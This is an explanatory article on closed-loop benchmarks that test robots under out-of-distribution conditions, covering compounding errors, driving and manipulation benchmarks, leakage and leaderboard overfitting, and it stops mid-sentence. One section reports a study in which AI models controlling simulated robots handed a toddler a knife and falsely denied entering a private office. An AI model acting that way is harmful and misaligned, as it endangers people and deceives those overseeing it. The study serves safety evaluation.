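# Benchmarks that test robots in closed loop on unseen, out-of-distribution scenarios

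## What these benchmarks are and why they were called for

An out-of-distribution benchmark for robots is a shared test of how well a robot copes with conditions unlike those in its training data. In a closed-loop benchmark, each action the robot takes changes what it meets next. Sinha and colleagues at Stanford University called for benchmarks of this kind in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022), a position paper about robots that depend on machine learning. They argued that roboticists needed community benchmarks with held-out scenarios, which developers may not use for training or tuning, and that these scenarios should come closer to the "organic failure modes" of a mature system, meaning the failures that arise on their own when a robot that already works well is in ordinary use.

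Their examples concern two imaginary robots. One is a drone that delivers parcels and relies on a learned vision model to avoid obstacles, and the other is a robot arm, or manipulator, that does chores in people's homes. Each has a policy, the program (usually a trained model) that turns what the robot senses into actions. A robot's autonomy stack is all the software that runs it, from perception and prediction to planning and control. One trained policy does nearly all of that work in some robots and is a single component in others. A scenario for the drone might be a particular street at dusk, with trees, pedestrians who move in a certain way, and a parcel to set down at one of the doors. An episode is one run through a scenario, ending in success, failure or a time limit.

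### Kinds of distribution shift

The drone's vision model receives an image x and must give it a label y, such as "pedestrian". The training pairs (x, y) come from a probability distribution P_train, and the pairs the drone encounters in testing or use come from P_test. A distribution shift means that P_test ≠ P_train. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

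Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, engineers train the drone on daytime images and then fly it at night, so the images look different but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, as when a company takes a pedestrian detector to a country where more people walk. Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input requires a different answer. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) gives a household example that fits, in which a robot has learned to fold clothes one way and its user wants them folded another way.

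A covariate shift can raise a model's error rate even though the model has not changed. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night, and 90% of its training conditions were daytime. Its average miss rate under those conditions is 3.8%. If half of the real flights take place at night, the rate rises to 11%. An engineer who knows the new mix can calculate this in advance by weighting each error by p_test(x)/p_train(x), which is 5 for night errors and about 0.56 for day errors. This method fails if the training conditions included no night, because the ratio's denominator is then zero and there are no night errors to reweight. The engineer then has to run the robot at night to measure its miss rate.

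A model can get worse even when p(y | x) stays fixed and the right answers are the same as before. This is because a trained model only approximates p(y | x), often using cues that happened to work in the training data. Sinha and colleagues imagine a robot arm that recognises cooking items partly by the kitchen behind them. That cue is missing when a pan is on a sofa.

These statistical categories come from the study of predictors and are a less neat fit for instruction-following policies. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes to a task by what they alter. A change is visual if the first camera images come from a different distribution, semantic if the language instruction differs, and behavioral if an expert would have to act differently. A change can belong to more than one category. Replacing a mug with a bowl, for example, changes both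 what the robot sees and how it must grasp the object. Shifts of the same kind can also affect performance by different amounts. *HUMANO* (2026), a simulated benchmark for humanoid robots, has seven controlled shifts, including changes to background, camera viewpoint and sensor noise. These three all change the input, but policies were especially sensitive to viewpoint and noise and coped better with new backgrounds, possibly because the training scenes already varied.

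The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is less precise than the formulas suggest. If any difference between P_test and P_train is enough, then every home is OOD for the arm, since pots, pans and clothing vary between households. Farquhar and Gal criticised this definition as ambiguous in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*. They offered a template for stating which shifts a piece of work covers, because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. For a robot benchmark, it is more useful to call a scenario OOD only when it differs from the training data in a way that may make the learned policy unreliable.

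### Failure without a shift

A model can also fail when P_test equals P_train. In their second view of the problem, which they call functional uncertainty, Sinha and colleagues ask which inputs a particular trained model f can be trusted on, rather than how two distributions differ. Because f learns from a finite sample, it may do badly on inputs that are rare in both training and use. If a kind of obstacle appears on average once in 10,000 images, a random training set of 10,000 images has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no example of it. A drone that processes several images a second will probably encounter one on its first day.

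A model may also handle an unfamiliar input well, so the two views can disagree in both directions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) made this point about runtime monitors, programs that check a model's predictions during operation and discard unsafe ones. Researchers had been grading monitors by how well they flag inputs unlike the training data. The paper's experiments on popular datasets showed that a monitor can do very well on that test and still give a false impression of safety. Guérin and colleagues proposed grading monitors on whether they catch wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts their notion of a model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, in work on landing aircraft by camera.

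Novelty is therefore a good guide to where a robot may fail, but benchmark designers still have to test whether it does. A benchmark made only of visibly strange scenarios will also miss some organic failures, which happen on ordinary streets when ordinary things are arranged in a rare way.

### Judging the whole robot

Whether an error is serious depends on what the robot does next. Suppose the drone's detector misses a distant bird of a breed absent from its training data, and later misses a nearby tree. An accuracy score counts each as one missed detection. The bird will probably make no difference to the flight, but the tree may end it, and at high speed a miss in a single image can leave no room to steer away. The drone can therefore be safe with one detector and dangerous with another that is equally accurate. *Robustness to out-of-distribution inputs via taskaware generative uncertainty*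 makes an earlier version of this point, that an unfamiliar input does not by itself make a situation unsafe.

The rest of the stack can also compensate for a failed component. If a drone's monitor reports that the detector has become unreliable, the drone can land, provided it avoids busy roads. An arm can leave an object it does not recognise, or compare its planned grasp with one from a more classical method. A test of the vision model alone does not measure any of this. Sinha and colleagues concluded that roboticists should assess the full system's competence over single decisions, whole episodes in which errors can build up, and the longer cycle of collecting data and retraining.

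The driving benchmark *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests self-driving models in CARLA, the simulator that most academic driving research uses. On a road completely blocked by vehicles, a model named TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in front of it, but planned to continue at full speed and crashed. A detection score would have counted this as a success. Scoring the whole system records the crash but doesn't identify its cause, so the researchers had to examine the model's intermediate outputs to find it.

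### What researchers had to make do with

In 2022 most closed-loop tests under shift were crude. Sinha and colleagues wrote that experimenters often had to settle for rudimentary interventions, and gave four kinds:

- showing roundabouts to a planner for highway driving, for which they pointed to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020);
- changing the lighting from day to night;
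- swapping cups for bowls, as in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), where an arm learned to grasp from 500 simulated mugs of varying proportions and then faced bowls;
- one-off hardware experiments such as sending a rover down unfamiliar hallways. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a robot that drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline in familiar kinds of surroundings and went back to the cautious behaviour in new ones.

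Experiments that make a single clean change are fine for testing a particular method, and their results are easy to interpret. But the experimenters choose the change, usually because they expect it to cause trouble, so these tests are unlikely to reveal the failures nobody expected, which matter most in deployment.

Sinha and colleagues gave two causes. The common simulators were inflexible, so building a new situation took a lot of work, and it takes great effort to develop a robot that is reliable even under normal conditions. The second cause matters because a shift can do little to lower the score of a robot that already performs poorly. In *Fail2Drive*, an older driving model named TCP had a driving score of 24.7 out of 100 on familiar routes and 24.5 on altered ones. This fall of less than 1% was the smallest among the study's seven learned models, but it doesn't show that TCP is robust,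 because its score was already low. Its success rate fell more, from 39.1% to 31.4%. Gerstenecker and colleagues confined their closer analysis to the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes.

Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) had already made a similar complaint in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*. They sorted existing practice into anecdotal demonstrations, offline datasets and organised challenges such as those of DARPA, the US defence research agency. They found that datasets could rarely be used to evaluate a machine that changes its own surroundings, and that challenges often rewarded solutions fitted to the contest. They asked for measures that would favour general solutions, but said little about what the scenarios should contain.

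Robots have improved a great deal since. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) placed 44 manipulation policies and the tasks of four simulated benchmarks on one scale, and estimated that the average policy's capability had doubled every 8.5 months since the end of 2022. Three of the four benchmarks no longer separate the best policies. A lack of competent robots is therefore a much weaker excuse than it was. But varied conditions are still difficult. On the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the median task with randomized scenes is 408 points harder than the median task with clean ones, and 400 points on that scale is a tenfold difference in difficulty. Randomized scenes are not always out-of-distribution, since a policy may have trained on similar ones. More direct evidence comes from *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark on which all four generalist policies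 in the tabletop tests did worse under out-of-distribution randomization than under in-distribution conditions.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark of the kind Sinha and colleagues had in mind needs scenarios, a simulator or physical site to run them in, rules about what must stay unseen, and a score. *Fail2Drive* has all of these. Its scenarios are 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, with 17 new classes of situation, such as animals crossing the road and cars parked at odd angles. Half of the routes contain a distribution shift, and each of those is paired with an ordinary route at the same place with the same traffic. To show that the altered routes are solvable, Gerstenecker and colleagues ran a privileged expert, a policy that receives the simulator's exact state. It successfully completed 95.3% of them.

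Choosing between real robots and simulation involves a trade-off. Fung and colleagues call tests on real robots the "gold standard", but these tests are slow and hard to reproduce. Simulations are repeatable but often get the fine physics of contact wrong. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of policies that take images and an instruction and output robot actions, orders evaluation methods from cheap and reproducible to close to real deployment. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) is near the deployment end, with 50 runs of a real robot for each tabletop task.

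Rules about what counts as unseen have to specify what is new. *UMI-Bench 1.0* combines familiar and unfamiliar objects with familiar and unfamiliar positions, so a robot that fails with a new bag in a new place can also be tested with the new bag in a familiar place. This gives four conditions in total. *Fail2Drive* forbids training on its routes, scenario definitions or digital objects. It allows pretraining on outside data because nobody can realistically trace all the data a large model was trained on, so P_train is partly unknown for policies built on such models.

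The simplest score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. The generalization gap measures the effect of a shift. It is the drop in score from in-distribution to shifted scenarios, which *Fail2Drive* expresses as a fraction of the in-distribution score. SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, succeeded on 79.3% of ordinary routes and 55.0% of altered ones, a gap of (79.3 − 55.0)/79.3, or about 31%. An average can hide poor performance on the tasks a user needs most. Sinha and colleagues imagine engineers who train the household arm on ten chores and tune it for the best mean result. The arm may end up good at loading dishwashers but poor at sweeping, and a family that mostly wants its floors swept will see far worse performance than the engineers measured in the lab.

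## Why a robot has to be tested in closed loop

In an open-loop test, an evaluator shows a policy recorded observations and compares its outputs with what an expert did at those moments. If the policy steers left where the expert drove straight, the evaluator records an error, but the next image still comes from the expert's path. In a closed-loop test, the car would go left and the policy would have to respond to what it saw from there. Open-loop tests are easier to run, and they work just as well for an image classifier because its label for one photograph doesn't affect the next. A robot's outputs do affect what it sees next, which changes how much harm a given error rate does.

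### How small errors compound

A car's steering policy can be trained by imitation, on images from a human driver's trips paired with the steering angles the driver chose. The driver kept close to the middle of the lane, so nearly every image shows the road from there. If the policy steers slightly too far to the right, the car is soon a few centimetres off centre and pointing a little towards the kerb. This view is less like the training images, so the next steering angle is more likely to be wrong, and the data contain few examples of a driver steering back. Each further error takes the car to views that are even rarer in the training data, until it leaves the road or something corrects it.

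Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. An episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a step spent off the road. J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, and π* is the expert. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. For plain imitation,

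J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The policy has up to T chances to make its first error, so the probability that it makes one is at most Tε. After that, it may be in states the expert never visited, where ε doesn't measure its performance, and it may incur the full cost on each of up to T remaining steps. These two factors of T give the bound its T². Ross and colleagues took the bound from earlier work by two of them and noted that it is tight, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with T².

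For example, if T = 50, ε = 0.001, and one error makes its own step and every later step bad, then step t is bad with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summing over the 50 steps gives about 1.3 bad steps per episode. About 95% of episodes contain no error, and in the rest about half the steps are bad on average. If errors did not spread, the expected number of bad steps would be Tε = 0.05. The policy agrees with the expert on 99.9% of recorded steps in both cases, so an open-loop test gives the same result for both. Doubling the episode length raises the expected number of bad steps to 4.9 if errors spread and to 0.1 if they do not.

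Interactive methods slow this growth by training on states that the policy reaches by itself. In DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, the current policy drives, the expert marks the right action for each state it visited, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. If a policy has error rate ε on its own states, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. When no recovery is possible, as when a drone has hit a power line, u can be as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. The guarantee for DAgger also assumes an expert who can advise on any state the policy reaches, a number of training rounds on the order of uT, and a mathematically convenient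 (strongly convex) loss function. Its ε is the error of the best available policy on the collected states, so it is small only if some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert there.

The T² bound uses an error rate measured on the expert's states, which a recording can supply. The uT bound uses an error rate measured on the policy's own states, which can only be sampled by running the policy. The need to run the policy is the basic argument for closed-loop testing. Both bounds describe the worst case, however, so finding out how far a particular robot's errors will spread takes an experiment.

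### Shifts the robot causes and shifts the world imposes

A robot can cause its own distribution shift, as a car does when it drifts towards the kerb. Other shifts come from outside, such as nightfall for a drone trained by day. Sinha and colleagues treat the two separately because a robot has some control over the shifts it causes. They imagine a drone that flies slowly and cautiously through a city while it gathers data on how others around it behave. If it then flies aggressively with models learned from those data, it will get into situations the data don't cover, even though the city has not changed. The drone can reverse that shift by slowing down.

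An outside shift can also start the compounding. Suppose nightfall raises ε in the example above from 0.001 to 0.01. An open-loop test on night recordings would show agreement with the expert falling from 99.9% to 99%, which looks minor. But if each error spoils the rest of the episode, the expected number of bad steps rises from 1.3 to 10.9 out of 50. An open-loop benchmark can therefore badly understate the effect of a shift.

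Average accuracy also misleads because the inputs within an episode resemble one another, so errors tend to come in runs. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers usually shuffle training images from many trips and many kinds of weather, but a car on one trip will probably meet only one kind of weather. More generally, Roy and colleagues note that the data a robot meets at any one time are very local, a small part of what it may meet over its lifetime.

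Suppose a drone hits an obstacle if its detector misses it in five images in a row, and the detector misses obstacles in 3% of images on average. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.03⁵, or about 1 in 41 million. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, one trip in 20 is foggy, and on those trips the detector misses obstacles in 60% of images, independently from one image to the next. The average is still 3%, but the probability of five misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.6⁵, or about 1 in 257.

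### What driving researchers found when they ran both tests

Driving offers the best evidence on how far open-loop scores can be trusted, because researchers have often run both open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same driving models. In an early comparison, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models that differed in architecture, training method and amount of data, from 0.2 to 80 hours of driving. In open loop, they measured the squared error between each model's steering angle and the expert's. In closed loop, they let each model steer through 25 trips in the CARLA simulator, in a town and weather absent from training, and used the expert's throttle and brake values so that they compared only steering.

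The correlation between steering error and success rate was only 0.39 in absolute value. Codevilla and colleagues had dropped the half of the models with the worst offline scores, and narrowing the range tends to weaken a correlation. Still, developers mostly need a metric to choose among decent models. Two of the models had similar prediction errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large steering error in a turn, but the error was too brief to affect its average much.

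The correlation rose to 0.54 when the validation data included recordings of the expert recovering from deliberate disturbances, and to 0.77 when it included views from cameras angled 30 degrees to each side as well as the forward one. A side camera shows roughly what the car would see if it pointed the wrong way, so these additions bring the validation data closer to the states a faulty policy reaches. Ignoring small steering errors also helped, giving a correlation of 0.65 with the forward camera alone. Weighting errors by speed or adding them up over successive steps made no improvement, even though a steady bias to one side will eventually cause a crash, while random errors may only make a car wobble around its path.

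#### nuScenes and the car's own motion

Open-loop testing remained common, and much of it used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Models predict where the car will go over the next three seconds, and the usual score is the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions (the L2 error). In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small neural network that received no camera or laser data, only the car's recent path, velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a far more complex system that uses cameras.

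Some of this success came from information that a car driving itself would not have. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues derived the command from the recording, setting it to "left" if the car moved more than two metres left in the next three seconds. The recent path also came from a human who had seen the road. If the human had begun to brake for a pedestrian, the model could extend the braking without any information about the pedestrian. In closed loop, there would be no human braking to extend. Zhai and colleagues called their model an "impractical toy" that could not function on real roads.

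The systems also had similar collision rates. VAD's was lower, at 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference was two or three cases out of 4,819. The metric was crude, since it placed objects on a grid of half-metre squares. It counted about 2% of the human driver's recorded paths as collisions, although the human had hit nothing.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the recent path from the inputs and got almost the same result. A network that received a command and the car's velocity, acceleration and heading data (driving researchers call the car's own motion "ego status") had an average error of 0.35 metres. A rule that continued straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for the camera-based system UniAD when UniAD received no motion data. The paper found that 73.9% of the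 nuScenes data showed straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right.

Li and colleagues also tested what VAD relied on. When they replaced its camera images with blank ones, its perception collapsed but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its velocity input to 100 metres per second, it planned absurd paths. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reported that setting the velocity input to zero raised VAD's error by more than 800%. Li and colleagues also proposed measuring the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road. The motion-only network did worse than UniAD on this metric, at 2.93% against 1.59%. A better open-loop metric can therefore expose some shortcuts, but it can't show whether a car that has begun to drift will recover.

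#### nuPlan

nuPlan, a benchmark that draws on 1,300 hours of real driving, lets evaluators score the same planner in open and closed loop. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) does this on 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, each lasting 15 seconds. The simulator gives planners a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so the results measure planning, not vision. In closed loop, the planner controls its own car, and other traffic either repeats its recorded movements or reacts to the car.

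The reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old that sets a car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* a safety margin, a the acceleration limit and δ a chosen exponent. The car accelerates unless it is near its target speed or too close to the vehicle ahead. Dauner and colleagues also used IDM as a planner and compared it with learned planners and their own planners, whose names begin with PDM. All scores are out of 100.

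| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules and learned | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Human's recorded path | replay | 100 | 94 | 80 |

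The planner with the best open-loop score, PDM-Open, was among the worst drivers, while IDM had the lowest open-loop score and drove better than every purely learned planner. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human, so its predictions were far from the recording, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, then extended its own small errors and veered off the road. Giving a simple version of PDM-Open the car's motion over the past two seconds also raised its open-loop score, from 69 to 72, but cut its score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. This supports the suspicion about nuScenes, because past motion helps a model predict what a human driver will do but can make the model drive worse when it is driving and the past motion is its own.

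PDM-Hybrid scored well on both the open-loop and closed-loop tests. In nuPlan, the controller that moves the car uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, whereas the open-loop score covers eight. Dauner and colleagues therefore took the path from PDM-Closed and let a learned model alter only the part after two seconds. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which counted both scores.

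*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, reports the same pattern but notes that IDM may have an unfair advantage, because the reactive traffic follows nearly the same rule as the IDM planner. That can't fully explain IDM's success, because it also scored higher than the learned planners against recorded traffic, though it beat PlanCNN by only 76 to 73. Results from 2023 planners also don't show that rules will always beat learning. The finding more likely to hold is that open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners in nearly opposite orders.

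### Whether better open-loop tests would be enough

Some researchers defend open-loop testing and blame its misleading results on the data and metrics. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that nuScenes was misleading because its test set is mostly straight driving, and that open-loop tests are valuable because they are efficient and speed up development. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark built from real traffic that covers more varied driving than nuScenes, partly supports this view. AD-MLP, the camera-free network of Zhai and colleagues, had the highest open-loop error of the models tested there and also did worst in closed loop, succeeding on only 1% of routes. Open-loop tests on hard scenarios can therefore identify a very bad driving model. But the paper still concludes that closed-loop evaluation is essential,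 and nuPlan's open-loop and closed-loop scores conflicted even though it includes 14 scenario types.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the 2018 comparison under harder conditions, using 82 model variants and 36 CARLA routes with traffic, averaging 1.5 kilometres. The online measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and rule-breaking. Two offline metrics that had looked promising in 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this score, and the best existing offline metric reached about 0.61.

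Aich and colleagues' own metric gives more weight to errors on inputs where the model is unsure. They measure this uncertainty by running the model several times on the same input, with random parts of the network switched off, and seeing how much its answers vary. The correlation with driving score rose to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they instead measured disagreement among several separately trained models. These figures may be somewhat too high, since many of the 82 variants differ only in training time or in how much of the network was switched off during testing. They also drove small vehicles in the real world. Their metric did best in controlled tests with traffic lights and moving toys, but on longer outdoor routes a plain average of action errors correlated better with the driving score. Such offline metrics could help a team decide which models to test in closed loop, but a correlation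 of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving score unexplained.

### Between open and closed loop

Several kinds of test fall between the two extremes, and each gives up some feedback to reduce cost or keep real data. Log replay is at the open-loop end. It plays back the whole recording, including the robot's own path, so the robot's actions have no effect on what happens. Li and colleagues explain that it has remained popular because the images are real and the traffic can be more complex and diverse than simulators can easily reproduce. Log replay also avoids the risk of a crash and doesn't require simulating how people would react.

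NAVSIM, a driving benchmark introduced in 2024, adds a short simulation. The model plans a path from real sensor data, and the simulator moves the car along it for a few seconds on a simplified overhead map. The plan is scored on collisions and progress instead of distance from the human's path, so it can score well even if it passes an obstacle on the other side from the human. According to Aich and colleagues, these scores agree with closed-loop results better than distance errors do. But other road users move as they did in the recording, and the model receives no new images as the car moves, so its errors cannot compound. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score tracked driving performance less closely in CARLA than it had on nuPlan, probably because of its assumptions about how other road users behave. NAVSIM's second version partly addresses these limits by also testing the model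 on views rendered from places near the recorded path, so that it has to plan from positions the human never occupied.

nuPlan's closed loop with recorded traffic goes further, because the planner replans throughout the 15 seconds and has to live with its own drift. The weakness is that the other cars are blind to it. If the planner brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind will keep coming, and for this reason nuPlan penalises only collisions that are the planner's fault. Recorded traffic also can't yield, hesitate or compete for a gap.

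Reactive traffic restores that exchange, but the result then depends on how well the simulated drivers behave. In the last row of the nuPlan table, the human's own path scored 94 among recorded cars and 80 among reactive ones, presumably because the reactive cars no longer did what the human had been responding to. CARLA also generates new camera images as the car moves, so it can test a whole autonomy stack, but its images and physics are artificial. Aich and colleagues mention potholes and brick roads, which affect real driving but which CARLA did not simulate.

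The choice of test therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to show. Log replay can test a detector on real night images at little cost. Testing whether a robot recovers after a shift requires at least a simulation in which the robot keeps acting, and testing whether it can merge into traffic requires other drivers who respond to it.

### The same situations in text and in a simulated robot

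A recent experiment extends the question from driving skill to safe and honest behaviour. General-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude can now control robots, but many safety tests for them consist of text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, published by Anthropic in December 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models first responded to each situation as a written hypothetical, then controlled a simulated robot in the same situation.

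The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when they controlled a robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures, and they warn that the counts therefore do not reflect real-world rates. They conclude that text-only evaluations can substantially overestimate how well a model's safety carries over to a robot.

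The robot and text conditions differed in more than feedback. In the text condition, the model read a description of the room, while in the robot condition it had to work out what was there from its observations. Some of the unsafe behaviour may therefore come from poor perception, which an open-loop test with still images might also catch. The false denials are harder to test that way, because they concern what the robot had done earlier in the episode. To find out how much the closed loop contributes, researchers could show the same models recorded images from the simulator and ask what they would do next.

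## Keeping the test scenarios unseen

A policy trained on a benchmark's scenarios can pass a closed-loop test and still fail in other scenarios. Designers hold scenarios back to prevent this, but information about them can reach the policy anyway, which machine-learning researchers call leakage.

Test scenarios can be too similar to training scenarios when both come from the same template, which fixes the room, the objects and the task and varies only a few details, such as exact positions. If developers train a household robot arm to pick up a mug beside a sink, and evaluators test it with the same mug three centimetres further left, the scenario is technically new, but nearly the same motion will work. Fixed starting states make the test even easier. If every test episode begins from one of 50 known arrangements, a policy can memorize a motion for each and barely use its cameras.

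Leakage can also happen without deliberate training on the scenarios. Developers who run the test after every change, and keep the changes that raise the score, gradually fit the policy to the test. The scenarios may also be in a large model's pretraining data, which nobody has fully checked.

### What LIBERO's training and test tasks share

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks, such as putting groceries in a basket. Liu, Zhu and colleagues released it in 2023 to study how well a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next (lifelong learning). Developers of vision-language-action (VLA) models then made it their standard test. They usually train a model on demonstrations of 40 tasks, in four suites of ten, and test it on the same tasks.

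Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, set out exactly what this leaves unchanged. They describe a task by its instruction l, its visual setting W, its objects O, the objects' initial arrangement R₀ and its success condition G. For a training task and the corresponding test task (marked with a prime),

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G.

Only R₀ differs, by amounts that Zhou and colleagues call visually imperceptible. LIBERO's software also includes a fixed list of starting states for each task, so every developer can test from the same states.

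Scores on this test have bunched near the top. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports seven methods scoring between 96.7% and 97.5%, with 2,000 episodes each. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so even the gap between the highest and the lowest could be chance. Yin and colleagues also ran their own model, one of the two at 97.5%, on LIBERO-Plus, a collection of altered LIBERO tasks. Without further training, it scored 78.4%.

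### How far scores fell on LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO alters the original tasks in five ways:

- the colour, texture or size of the objects;
- where the objects start;
- the wording of the instruction, with the same meaning;
- the task itself, with a different target object or action built from elements of the training data;
- the surroundings, such as the background and lighting.

Evaluators can combine these freely, except that a changed task always stands alone, because some combinations would be impossible to carry out.

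Zhou and colleagues tested three VLA models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task. All three had scored above 90% on standard LIBERO. When objects moved or the task changed, they nearly collapsed. Wizwand's *Robotic Manipulation on LIBERO-Pro (test)*, a web page that compiles published results, lists these success rates for the same models:

| Model | Instruction reworded | Objects look different | Objects moved | Task changed |
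|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97.2% | 93.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 96.0% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

π0.5 coped best with moved objects, and in one suite it still succeeded 38% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues increased the displacement gradually, OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, while π0.5 lasted until about 0.4.

Other trials suggest that the apparent robustness in the first two columns arises because the model ignores its instruction, so rewording the instruction has no effect. Zhou and colleagues swapped a bottle of salad dressing for a can of alphabet soup, then told the model to put the dressing in a basket. The arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the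 arm made almost the same movements as before.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorization. The sharp drop in performance when objects are moved could also be due to limited data, since a policy trained to reach for a bottle in one place has few examples of reaching elsewhere. The tests with the missing bottle and the nonsense instruction are better evidence, although they are illustrations without reported success rates. The benchmark is also partly responsible, because if each training scene comes with only one instruction, a policy can score perfectly without learning to interpret it.

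*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had nearly saturated LIBERO-PRO by October 2026. The tests let the model study training material first and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The altered tasks are therefore solvable, and the earlier failures came from the policies and their training. But LIBERO-PRO had been public for a year by then, so its tasks may also have been in the model's pretraining data.

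### Tuning against the score

A developer can overfit to a test simply by taking it many times. Suppose 50 policies are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and each runs 100 independent episodes. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 such scores lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best policy will score about

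50% + 2.25 × 5% ≈ 61%.

The 11 extra points are luck, and the winner's expected score on 100 new episodes would be 50%. The best of 500 policies would score about 65%, so the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. Running more episodes reduces it. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official LIBERO-PRO protocol as running 200 episodes for each combination of suite and alteration. With that many episodes, the best of 50 equal policies would score about 58%.

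Tuning inflates benchmark scores more when the scenarios are fixed and developers can see which ones a policy passed. Suppose each policy solves a random half of the scenarios and gets the same result every time it repeats one. Between them, seven policies will solve 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99%, of the scenarios. A developer could build a policy that recognises each scenario from its first image and copies whichever of the seven had solved it. This policy would score about 99% on the benchmark and 50% on new scenarios.

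Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). The scoring server stores the best score so far and publishes a new entry's score only if it beats that best by more than a set step. The published score is rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the server returns the old best score. If the best is 50% and the step is 5 points, developers whose new policy scores 53% learn only that it didn't improve enough. This prevents them from accumulating many tiny gains that may be noise.

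Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score then stays close to the true one, even if developers choose each entry in light of all earlier replies. For k entries and n test cases, the error is at most on the order of

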